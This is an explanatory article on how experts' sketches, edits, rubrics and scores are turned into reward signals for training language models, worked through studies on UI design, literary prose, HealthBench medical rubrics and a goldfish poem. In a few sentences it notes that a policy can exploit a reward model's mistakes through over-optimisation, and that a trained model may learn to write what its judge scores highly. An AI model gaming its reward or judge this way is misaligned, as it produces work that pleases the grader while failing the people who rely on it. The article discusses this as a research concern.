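Designers made more remarks per page when sketching than when typing comments, and the remarks were more specific, probably because pointing at a button is quicker than describing where it is. The average remark on a sketch was 42 characters long, against 87 for a typed comment. Designers who could draw a box would write "make this text larger", while those with only a text field tended to write that the screen had poor information hierarchy, which is much harder for a model to act on.

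Agreement on rankings was at chance level. This may reflect the choice of pairs rather than designers' ability to rank, because UIClip had already removed the worst pages and the two screenshots were often about equally good. In a revision pair, by contrast, a professional has spent three and a half minutes improving one version. The judges were also researchers in human–computer interaction rather than designers, so some of the disagreement may come from a difference in taste between the two groups.

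Revisions also avoid some conflicts between experts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout screen where the total price is hard to find. One designer might put the total in a bright colour, and another might move it to an empty part of the screen. If they had to choose between these two designs, they would disagree and give the reward model contradictory labels. But both revisions improve on the original, so the reward model can learn from both.

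### Fifty rankings or three revisions

At the $120 an hour that one advert offers designers, a ranking costs about 42 cents, a sketch $2.40 and a revision $6.90. To compare their value, we need to know how much a wrong label hurts. A standard result in learning theory is that random errors raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of labels that are right. Turned round, n labels are worth about

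$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(2p-1)^2$$

error-free ones. If we treat the judges' choices as correct, the 64 revisions are worth 64 × 0.522², or about 17 error-free pairs. The 181 sketches are worth 13, the 152 comments 3, and the 1,063 rankings less than one.

So revisions and sketches come out close together, and rankings are nearly worthless. But the result for rankings is sensitive to small changes in how often the judges agreed with them. If the judges had agreed with 56.4% of the rankings, rankings would have been worth as much as revisions, and at 60%, more than twice as much. If each form received a quarter of the judges' choices, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points, so a true rate of 56% is just about possible.

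A developer could also raise agreement among designers by showing them pairs that differ more in quality, but the reward model learns less from easy pairs. Once it can distinguish a broken page from a decent one, it needs training on the close cases, which are the ones experts disagree about.

### From 181 sketches to a trained model

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback. Each model started as a copy of a UIClip version that had not been trained on human preferences. UIClip turns a screenshot and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. The score rises when the screenshot matches a text that combines the page's description with the words "well-designed", and falls when it matches a text that contains the words "poor design".

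To learn from a preference pair, the reward model scores both screenshots, and training reduces this loss:

$$L(s^+, s^-) = \max\{0,\; s^- - s^+ + m\}$$

Here s⁺ is the score of the page the designer preferred, s⁻ is the score of the other page, and m is a small margin, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.01. Suppose the preferred page scores 0.30 and the other page 0.32. The loss is 0.32 − 0.30 + 0.01, or 0.03, and training adjusts the model to shrink it. If the preferred page scores 0.35 instead, the expression is negative, so the loss is zero and the model stays as it is. The Bradley–Terry formula, by contrast, keeps pushing the scores apart, if only slightly, however large the gap is.

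A reward model could memorise so few pairs. Wu and colleagues therefore changed only the last layer of the network and trained for just 100 steps of 32 pairs each. UIClip, rather than a designer, labelled about half of those pairs, including bad pages of the kind the designers never saw. This means the training used each sketch pair about nine times.

The next step was to improve the model that writes the pages. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 32 candidates for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, which came to roughly 400,000 pages. Software rendered each page as a screenshot, and the reward model scored it. For each description, Wu and colleagues labelled the page with the highest score as the chosen one and a random page from the other 31 as the rejected one. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder on these pairs with an algorithm called ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, which reduces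 the loss

$$L = -\log P^+ - \lambda \log \frac{o^+}{o^+ + o^-}, \qquad o = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

P⁺ is the average probability the model gives to each token of the chosen page, P⁻ is the same for the rejected page, and o⁺ and o⁻ are the matching odds. The first term is ordinary imitation of the chosen page. The second has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with odds in place of exponentiated scores. If the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the fraction is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. Training raises this fraction by making the chosen page more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight λ was 1.

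The model wrote all its pages before training began, so this is not online reinforcement learning. Because the scores only decided which page to label as chosen, a small difference in score counted the same as a large one. The method is simpler to run than online reinforcement learning and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Training only the reward model on revisions limits what the language model can learn from them. Wu and colleagues argue that revisions are valuable partly because excellent designs are uncommon and a model is unlikely to produce them by itself. But in their set-up, only the reward model was trained on the revised pages, while Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on the best of its own 32 attempts. To teach entirely new designs, a developer would have to convert the revised pages into code and give them to the language model as examples to imitate.

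### Which models the judges preferred

The same six researchers were shown pairs of pages from different models and chose the better page in each pair, without knowing which model had written which. They made 405 choices among six models, or about 27 for each pair of models.

The model trained with sketches was rated highest, followed by the one trained with revisions, although the difference between them was not statistically significant. Both were significantly better than the original Qwen2.5-Coder and the model trained with rankings. The models trained with comments and rankings were rated slightly lower than the original, but not significantly so. This is roughly the order that the calculation of error-free pairs predicts, which suggests that the agreement figures measured something useful about the data.

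A sixth model, trained with UIClip's scores and no feedback from designers, also improved on the original, mainly by avoiding obvious mistakes such as overlapping text. Part of the gap between the original model and the one trained with sketches is therefore due to UIClip rather than the designers.

Wu and colleagues also used the reward model trained on sketches to train two other Qwen models, and both improved significantly. The better of them, Qwen3-Coder, then beat GPT-5, a much larger model and one of the strongest available in 2025. But even before this training, Qwen3-Coder was significantly better than the Qwen2.5-Coder model that had learned from the sketches, so moving to a newer model helped more than the designers' feedback had.

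The judges are the weakest part of the evidence. The same six researchers rated the quality of both the feedback and the models, so their tastes affected both results in the same direction. If they liked the kind of changes that sketches produce, they would tend to agree with the sketch pairs and later prefer the model that had learned from them. Hiding the source of each page prevents deliberate favouritism but not this bias. Ratings from designers outside the team would have been a better test.

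### Eight thousand edits to AI prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues built LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a collection of writers' edits to paragraphs written by language models. They took paragraphs from sources such as *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times* and had a language model write a question that each one could answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered a third of the questions. Eighteen writers, most of them with a master's degree in creative writing, made 8,035 edits to the resulting 1,057 paragraphs, or about eight per paragraph.

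The writers labelled each edit with the fault it corrected. To find the labels, Chakrabarty and colleagues had first let eight writers describe faults in their own words, and then merged the 50 descriptions into seven categories:

- awkward word choice and phrasing (28% of edits)
- poor sentence structure (20%)
- unnecessary or redundant exposition (18%)
- clichés (17%)
- purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense (the remaining 17% together)

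The writers could choose "other" but did so only ten times. All three models had similar faults in similar proportions. For example, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. One paragraph described Janet lying in bed with her mind "a whirlpool of restless thoughts". The writer changed this to say that she couldn't sleep, and a language model given the same sentence made almost the same edit. Adding detail is harder. Where a character's irritation turned into a strange calm, the writer added the thought that the noise at least meant someone else was awake. The model added that the thumping lulled her into a trance-like state, which made the passage longer but no more specific.

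The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Developers often avoid this form of feedback because people use the scale differently. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so a 5 was a low mark from the first writer and a high one from the second. Chakrabarty and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each writer's average, dividing by the standard deviation and rescaling the results to run from 1 to 10. The correction assumes that each writer received paragraphs of about the same quality, which is plausible here because the researchers shuffled the tasks.

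Using edits as preference pairs also assumes that the edited version is better. To check this, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by another writer and one edited by a language model. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The assumption mostly holds, although the writers' rankings agreed only moderately with one another.

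Each paragraph cost about $4 and took about seven minutes. That is twice as long as a designer spent on a revision, but each paragraph also received two scores and about eight labelled corrections. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they marked only some of the same passages, and one made 50% more edits than the others. As with the checkout screen, these differences don't make the pairs contradictory.

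### A reward model that learned from the edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models for writing quality on a larger version of LAMP, with 1,282 paragraphs. One kind of model learned from pairs, predicting which of two paragraphs was the edited one. Another learned from the writers' scores, and a third learned from both.

These models were tested on 4,729 judgements from five collections, most of which recorded expert opinion or used a proxy for it. GPT-4o picked the better text 40.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, reached 51.7%, and the newer o3 reached 64.3%. The best trained reward model, which had learned from both pairs and scores, reached 74.3% despite being far smaller than any of these models.

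GPT-4o did worse than random because it had a consistent bias. In one collection, each pair contains a paragraph by an author such as Alice Munro and an AI imitation of it. GPT-4o chose the human paragraph only 7.5% of the time. The reward model chose it 99.8% of the time, but Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text with no training in literary quality, chose it every time. A reward model that learns from edits to AI prose could therefore do well on this collection just by recognising AI prose.

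The five collections count equally towards the overall figure. Without the AI imitations, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. If the LAMP paragraphs held out of the training data are also excluded, o3 leads by 70.8% to 66.3%. The edits clearly taught the reward model to spot the faults of AI writing, but they gave it no advantage over o3 on the other three collections. On a collection of ordinary users' preferences, the reward model scored 51%, which fits the earlier evidence that experts and crowds like different things.

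The test also offers some evidence about the form of feedback, since the small reward models all used the same paragraphs. The one that learned only from scores reached 73.4%, against 67.7% for the one that learned only from pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the reward model, pairs did better, at 57.6% against 47.9% for scores. When Chakrabarty and colleagues added short written reasons for each preference to Llama's training data, its result with pairs rose to 70.2%. A language model wrote these reasons, following examples by two professional writers, so a few expert comments may be enough to produce a large improvement.

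Finally, nine professional writers tested the small reward model on new texts. Models trained on LAMP edited each of 100 drafts 20 times. GPT-4o and Llama had written the drafts, which covered fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The writers then ranked the original draft, a random edited version and the edited version that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the highest-scoring edit.

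Across all the pairs, the writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time. This rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point out of ten. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when it was more than three points. A developer could therefore ignore small gaps or send those pairs to a human. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished texts. Training a policy to raise its score would be a harder test because of over-optimisation.

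### Matching the form to the work

Edits suit experts who can repair a draft in a few minutes, such as translators, copy-editors and lawyers marking up a contract. They often make such edits in their ordinary work. The designers in the Apple study estimated that they spent 33% of their time on tasks like revising, 26% on tasks like commenting, 26% on tasks like sketching and only 9% on tasks like ranking. If clients' confidentiality allowed it, a developer could in principle collect "before" and "after" versions from existing files without giving the experts extra work.

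An edit is less useful when the draft needs a different idea. A poet can improve every line of a goldfish poem without giving it an idea worth writing about. The LAMP writers worked on single paragraphs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that this misses problems of structure and theme in longer pieces. A choice between two complete poems can reward the better idea, even if the poet can't explain what makes it better. Choices are also the cheapest form of feedback when the outputs differ enough for experts to agree.

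Comments suit work in which a fault is quick to name but slow to fix. A doctor can write in ten seconds that a treatment plan ignores the patient's kidney disease, while rewriting the plan might take half an hour. How useful the comment is depends on whether a model can act on it. In the LAMP study, language models edited no better when told which passages a writer had marked than when they looked for faults themselves. The edited paragraphs had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases, so the difficulty lay in the rewriting. Wu and colleagues expect comments to become more useful as models get better at carrying them out, and models have improved a great deal since the one used in their study. Comments can also go into written criteria or help to train a reward model during a run, and neither use requires a rewrite.

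Scores are most useful when absolute quality matters. A comparison can show that one reply to a patient is better than another, but not that either is safe to send. Experts use scales very differently, so a developer who needs scores should have each expert rate enough outputs to show how that expert uses the scale.

Most of this matching is inference. Only the Apple study compared several forms of feedback from the same experts in the same amount of time, and it covered one kind of work and didn't include scores. In the LAMP studies, the writers never chose between two unedited paragraphs, so we don't know whether choices would have trained a worse reward model for the same money. The Apple comparison took 21 designers about an hour each. At $120 an hour, repeating it would cost around $2,500, a tiny fraction of the price of a contract for preference data. A developer moving into law or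 medicine could run the same test before deciding which form of feedback to buy.

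## Rubrics written by experts and applied by a model

Scores, choices, comments and edits all require an expert to read the model's outputs. With a rubric, the expert instead writes a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A second language model, the *judge model*, checks whether each output meets each criterion, and software turns the results into a reward. The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to thousands of outputs.

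*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they break down quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small requirements. Rubrics for training are usually atomic. When Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler what data would most improve a model's poetry, Foody described a similar rubric, in which the model gains points if the poem evokes a certain idea and loses points if it says a certain thing.

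Writing a rubric takes much longer than choosing between two poems. If each rubric took two hours at the poet's $150 an hour, 1,000 rubrics would cost $300,000, compared with $12,500 for 5,000 choices. A reward model trained on choices can also score poems on any subject, while a rubric written for a poem about a goldfish can't be used to score a poem about a war. The advantage of rubrics is that they give the developer a standard that anyone can read and correct.

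### Writing and testing the criteria

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that expert rubrics work. Surge's training set contains 1,000 prompts, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. A small model trained on it met more of the criteria on new prompts.

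Before writing criteria, the expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants and why. Suppose a user asks for help improving their Spanish and includes a fluent summary of an economics article they are reading in Spanish. An expert who considered only the request might write criteria that reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and training would then teach the model to give such lists to advanced learners.

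Next, the expert decides how much each criterion should cover. Mehta and colleagues aim for the smallest unit that still means something. The usual advice is to test one thing at a time, and they found that following it literally makes the reward worse. For example, if a user asks for the total of an invoice, an expert could write four criteria: the answer gives a total, gives it in dollars, shows two decimal places and has the right number. An answer with only the number wrong would earn three-quarters of the marks, but it would earn none under the single criterion "gives the total as $1,284.50".

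Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much the size of a criterion affects scores. They used HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria required "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate criteria that shared the original points, then had the same judge grade the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points on conversations with "at least one" criteria and rose by about 19 on those with "all" criteria. Neither version is always right, since a physician may intend any one item to be enough.

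These changes did not alter the ranking of six different models. They could matter more in training, where the answers all come from one model and differ less.

The expert then checks that the judge applies each criterion as intended. They grade a reference answer by hand and compare their verdicts with the judge's. If the two disagree, the expert looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewords it. The expert also edits the answer until the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too, because a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the expert about any good answer.

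In one case, a criterion said that a poem should "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart" because both begin with *h*, though few readers would hear this as alliteration. The expert changed the criterion to specify the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions. Surge's experts also put the correct answer into any criterion about a fact, so that the judge can check the response against it instead of relying on its own knowledge.

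### How reliable the judge is

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used software they had built to test model judges on sets of graded work. On university chemistry answers graded by people, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions. With five graded answers as examples, it reached 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In earlier research, a much smaller model trained on graded answers had reached 86.8%, so a developer with plenty of hand-graded work may do better to train a judge on it.

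The software queries the judge separately for each criterion, because when the judge grades all the criteria at once, a favorable verdict on one may affect the others. This takes a lot of computation. If a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt with 19 criteria, the judge must return 304 verdicts.

Yes-or-no questions probably also help. On 100 invented chatbot conversations, the same judge was right about factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question, 87% of the time. On four qualities with graded scales, such as helpfulness, it gave the exact mark 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the set had only one yes-or-no question.

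### From verdicts to a reward

Mehta and colleagues sort the criteria into required, bonus and penalty criteria, and combine the judge's verdicts as follows:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c \;-\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - s_c)$$

Here s_c is 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the share of required criteria that the output meets. The second adds to the reward for bonus criteria, and the third subtracts from it for penalty criteria that the output fails. The developer chooses α and β, which set the size of the bonus and the penalty. For the 1,000 prompts above, Surge set both to zero, so the reward was the share of required criteria met.

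Suppose a parent asks for a short poem for a six-year-old whose goldfish, Captain, has died. A poet might write this rubric:

- **Required:** the poem names Captain; it has at most 12 lines; a six-year-old would know every word; it says plainly that Captain has died.
- **Bonus:** it includes a detail of Captain's life in the tank; the last line returns to an image from the first.
- **Penalty:** it does not promise that Captain will come back; it does not suggest that the child was to blame.

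Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.5. One poem has 14 lines but meets the other three required criteria. It includes a detail from the tank, and it promises that Captain will come back. Its reward is 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.60. Without the promise, the reward would be 0.85.

The poet has to word each penalty criterion so that a poem meets it by avoiding the mistake, because the formula subtracts 1 − s_c. If the first penalty criterion instead read "the poem promises that Captain will come back", a poem with the promise would lose nothing and a poem without it would lose 0.25. The two rewards would swap, and training would teach the model to make the promise.

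Other systems use the opposite convention. In Autorubric, a criterion with a negative weight describes the mistake itself, and the output loses points when the judge finds it. A developer who moves a rubric between systems with different conventions therefore has to reword these criteria or change how the software scores them.

### Why 28 out of 30 is better than a fail

A developer could instead give a reward of 1 to an answer that meets every criterion and 0 to all others. With 30 criteria, an answer that met 28 and one that met 15 would both get 0. The formula would give them 0.93 and 0.50 if all 30 criteria were required.

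Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 30 only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. If it writes 16 answers, there is about a 50% chance that none of them meets all 30. With an all-or-nothing reward, all 16 then score 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With partial credit, some answers will almost always score higher than others. Even the best model in June 2026 met every criterion only 40.4% of the time on Surge's 75 public test prompts.

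The drawback is that an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets the same reward whichever two it fails. A schedule that breaks two formatting rules would score as well as one that books the same surgeon into two operations at once. Developers can prevent this by giving important criteria more weight.

### What HealthBench shows about physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle conversations about health. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. That is about ten criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe mistakes.

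OpenAI also collected physicians' own verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though the questions were yes-or-no. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two who answered at random in that proportion would agree 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, their actual agreement corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4.

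The original judge, GPT-4.1, did about as well as a physician. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. Its macro F1 score, which gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones, was 0.709 out of a possible 1.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest came from how a particular physician judged a particular answer. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked information or contained ambiguous wording, compared with 13% when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty did not affect how often they disagreed. An expert who writes prompts for training can therefore reduce disagreement a little by including the patient's age, medicines and other relevant facts.

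A model judge can agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with one another and still score more generously than another judge. In *MeditronFO* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% when judged by GPT-4.1, 59.9% by Gemma 4 31B and 69.3% by Qwen3 30B. Gemma's macro F1 against physicians was 0.698, slightly above the 0.672 that physicians achieved against one another. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on general ones, so changing the judge could change which answer scores higher. That could affect training, whereas a uniform shift in scores would do little harm.

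### Errors that no criterion covers

A physician who writes criteria in advance can't foresee every mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into a copy of each answer. Doctors and other reviewers checked a sample, and 80% of their reviews found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

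Under HealthBench's criteria, the original answer outscored a copy with a planted error 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The figure would be 100% if the criteria caught every planted error and 50% if they caught none. The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe version.

Criteria written for a specific question did better than general ones, at 61% against 54%. They often caught advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. They rarely caught wrong doses, which the reviewers agreed were serious, because the physician writing them would have had to guess which drugs and numbers an answer might mention. A doctor reading the finished answer would be much more likely to notice a wrong dose.

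Farrow and colleagues also split the answers into separate claims and checked each one with a web search. On pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong too, since nobody had verified the original answers.

The point values are another weakness. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned them without a clear reason for weighting one criterion above another, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Those criteria would be easier to defend, but they would not help with questions that the guidelines don't cover.

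### Training a model on rubrics

HealthBench was built as a test, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for training. The team, at Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o turned each reference answer into a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

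"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge model decided whether the answer met each criterion, and software divided the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (common mistakes) 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and scored the answer from 1 to 10. The implicit version did slightly better. On HealthBench, it improved the score by up to 31% over training with a judge that scored answers without a rubric. Using one general rubric for all prompts worked less well than using a separate rubric for each.

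In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
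| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test favours training with rubrics, because HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. The model may have partly learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. But the methods without rubrics used the same judge, so the judge alone doesn't explain the differences.

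Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. They intended every pitfall to describe avoiding a mistake, but one in a sample rubric describes the mistake itself: the answer "does not mention the risks" of correcting the excess acid in a patient's blood too quickly.

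Under the explicit version, a dangerous answer that recommended all 780 units might earn credit only for the formula and the patient's figures, or 1.7 of 5.3 points. If the judge read the pitfall literally, that answer would gain 0.9 points for leaving out the warning, and a fully correct answer would lose 0.9 for including it. The gap between them would shrink from 3.6 points to 1.8. A judge might guess what the author meant, but testing the criterion on an altered answer would have exposed the problem.

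### Whether the expert has to write the rubric

If a model can write equally good criteria, developers can save most of the money. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written criteria with model-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better answer. Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

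| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between the models' own rubrics and the human ones was about 27 points for most judges, and ranged from 22 to 28. Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% with up to 32 of its own rubrics, but reached 75% with two human criteria per prompt.

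One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Human-written criteria didn't prevent every mistake. In one case the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still chose it for its explanation.

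Mehta and colleagues cite the 27-point gap in support of expert rubrics, but it probably overstates the benefit for ordinary prompts because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, some judges did worse than guessing.

The Scale AI results point the other way. Models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, while those trained on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. The difference is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better, but it gives no sign that the physicians' were. Without reference answers, the model's rubrics led to a score only 2.8 points below the physicians'. This gap is much smaller than the 27-point one, perhaps because a training run averages over thousands of prompts, many of them easier than the pairs in RubricBench.

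The expert knowledge came from the reference answers, and the model only had to turn it into criteria. A developer who already has good answers can therefore have a model draft the criteria and pay experts to correct them. But developers most need expert feedback when good answers don't yet exist, and then someone still has to say what a good answer contains.

Better methods may reduce that need. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write several rubrics, choose the one that best separates sample answers, and then add or remove criteria. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best alternative automatic method. Training on these rubrics also improved HealthBench performance by 4.5% over the strongest rival automatic generator, but the comparison did not include physicians. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics missed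 detailed clinical criteria that experts had included, and that showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions helped.

How rubrics are produced also matters for writing tasks. In *Writer-R1* (2026), fine-tuning with rubrics that a model had produced in one step gave no improvement over fine-tuning without rubrics. Results did improve when the model produced the rubrics more slowly, first collecting possible criteria and then merging them.

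### Whether a rubric can capture taste

Cowen raised a more basic objection in his interview with Foody. He summarised Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* as saying that taste is exactly what a rubric can't capture. If so, rubrics written by poets would leave out the taste that makes the poets worth $150 an hour. Foody replied that developers can instead have people with taste choose between pairs of outputs.

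The objection is hard to avoid when writing criteria for a poem. A judge can check whether the last line returns to an image from the first, but many good poems don't do this and many bad ones do. "The ending moves the reader" is closer to what the poet cares about, but it leaves the decision to the judge model's taste, which can be badly wrong, as when GPT-4o preferred AI imitations to established authors in tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Farrow and colleagues found something similar in medicine, where results depended much more on the choice of judge with a general rubric than with a specific one.

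*R2-Write* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. Three experts reviewed judge models' marks for 100 pieces of writing, half of them creative, and agreed with about 90% of the marks. But the experts saw the models' marks and reasons before giving their opinion, which makes agreement more likely. They could also agree that a story met the criteria without thinking it was good.

Foody's reply has a sound basis. If two poems meet every criterion, a rubric gives them the same score, but a poet can still prefer one. Zhang and colleagues saw a judge faced with such a tie invent a reason that wasn't in the rubric, and they acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not suit creative writing. Panels of experts often agree well on creative work without set criteria, so a reward model also seems to have something to learn.

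It is less clear how much of this a reward model can learn. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained one that matched professional writers' choices only about two-thirds of the time, and they did not compare it with a rubric. A better test would be to have poets choose between poems that all meet the same rubric, train a reward model on those choices, and see whether it could predict the poets' choices between new poems.

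Developers can combine methods. *OpenRubrics* (2025) starts from pairs of answers in which one is already marked as preferred, has a model write criteria that explain the preference, and keeps the criteria that lead to the same choice. This could put part of a poet's taste into words, and the choices that no criteria can explain would show how much of that taste remains unstated. For the poem about Captain, a developer could use the rubric to reject poems that are too long or make false promises, then rank the rest with a reward model trained on poets' choices.

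## What a model learns from a score alone

The training algorithm receives one number per draft, with no explanation, and treats it the same way whether it came from a poet, a reward model or a rubric. How much the model learns depends on how the algorithm uses that number, how much information the number contains and what the model could already write.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a poet scores four drafts of a goldfish poem at 40, 55, 60 and 85 out of 100. A widely used training algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, first converts each score r into an *advantage*. This measures how far the draft lies above or below the average for the same prompt:

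$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 16.2, so the advantages are about −1.23, −0.31, 0 and 1.54. Leaving out some refinements, GRPO then changes the model's parameters, θ, in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

G is the number of drafts, x is the prompt, and y with subscripts i and t is token t of draft i. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely at that point. Multiplying it by 1.54 raises the probability of the best draft's tokens, multiplying it by −1.23 lowers the probability of the worst draft's, and the draft that scored 60 has no effect.

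At some point in the poem, the model might have a 20% chance of writing "bowl" and an 80% chance of writing "tank". If we adjusted only this choice, with a step size of 0.1, the probability of "bowl" would rise to about 24% if the word appeared in the best draft, or fall to about 17% if it appeared in the worst. Real steps are much smaller, and GRPO limits how far one update can change any token's probability. The model's other poems also change slightly, because the same parameters produce them.

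Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. If the poet had scored the drafts 59, 60, 60 and 61, the best one would have an advantage of 1.41, almost as high as before, although a one-point difference may be noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the drafts score nearly the same. With pass-or-fail rewards, these are the easiest and hardest prompts. A small improvement on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as on one it solves half the time, according to the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

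### Which line earned the score

The update formula multiplies the whole sum over tokens by the advantage, so every token in a draft gets the same advantage. If the poet gave the best draft 85 because of its last line, training also makes its clumsy third line more likely. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. In a written comment, the poet could say which line was good, which is one reason researchers have compared scores with written feedback.

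Comparing several drafts solves part of the problem. Suppose the four drafts share some features, and we add up the advantages of the drafts that have each one:

| Feature | Scores of the drafts that have it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain last line | 85 and 60 | 1.54 |
| 20 lines instead of 12 | 85 and 55 | 1.23 |
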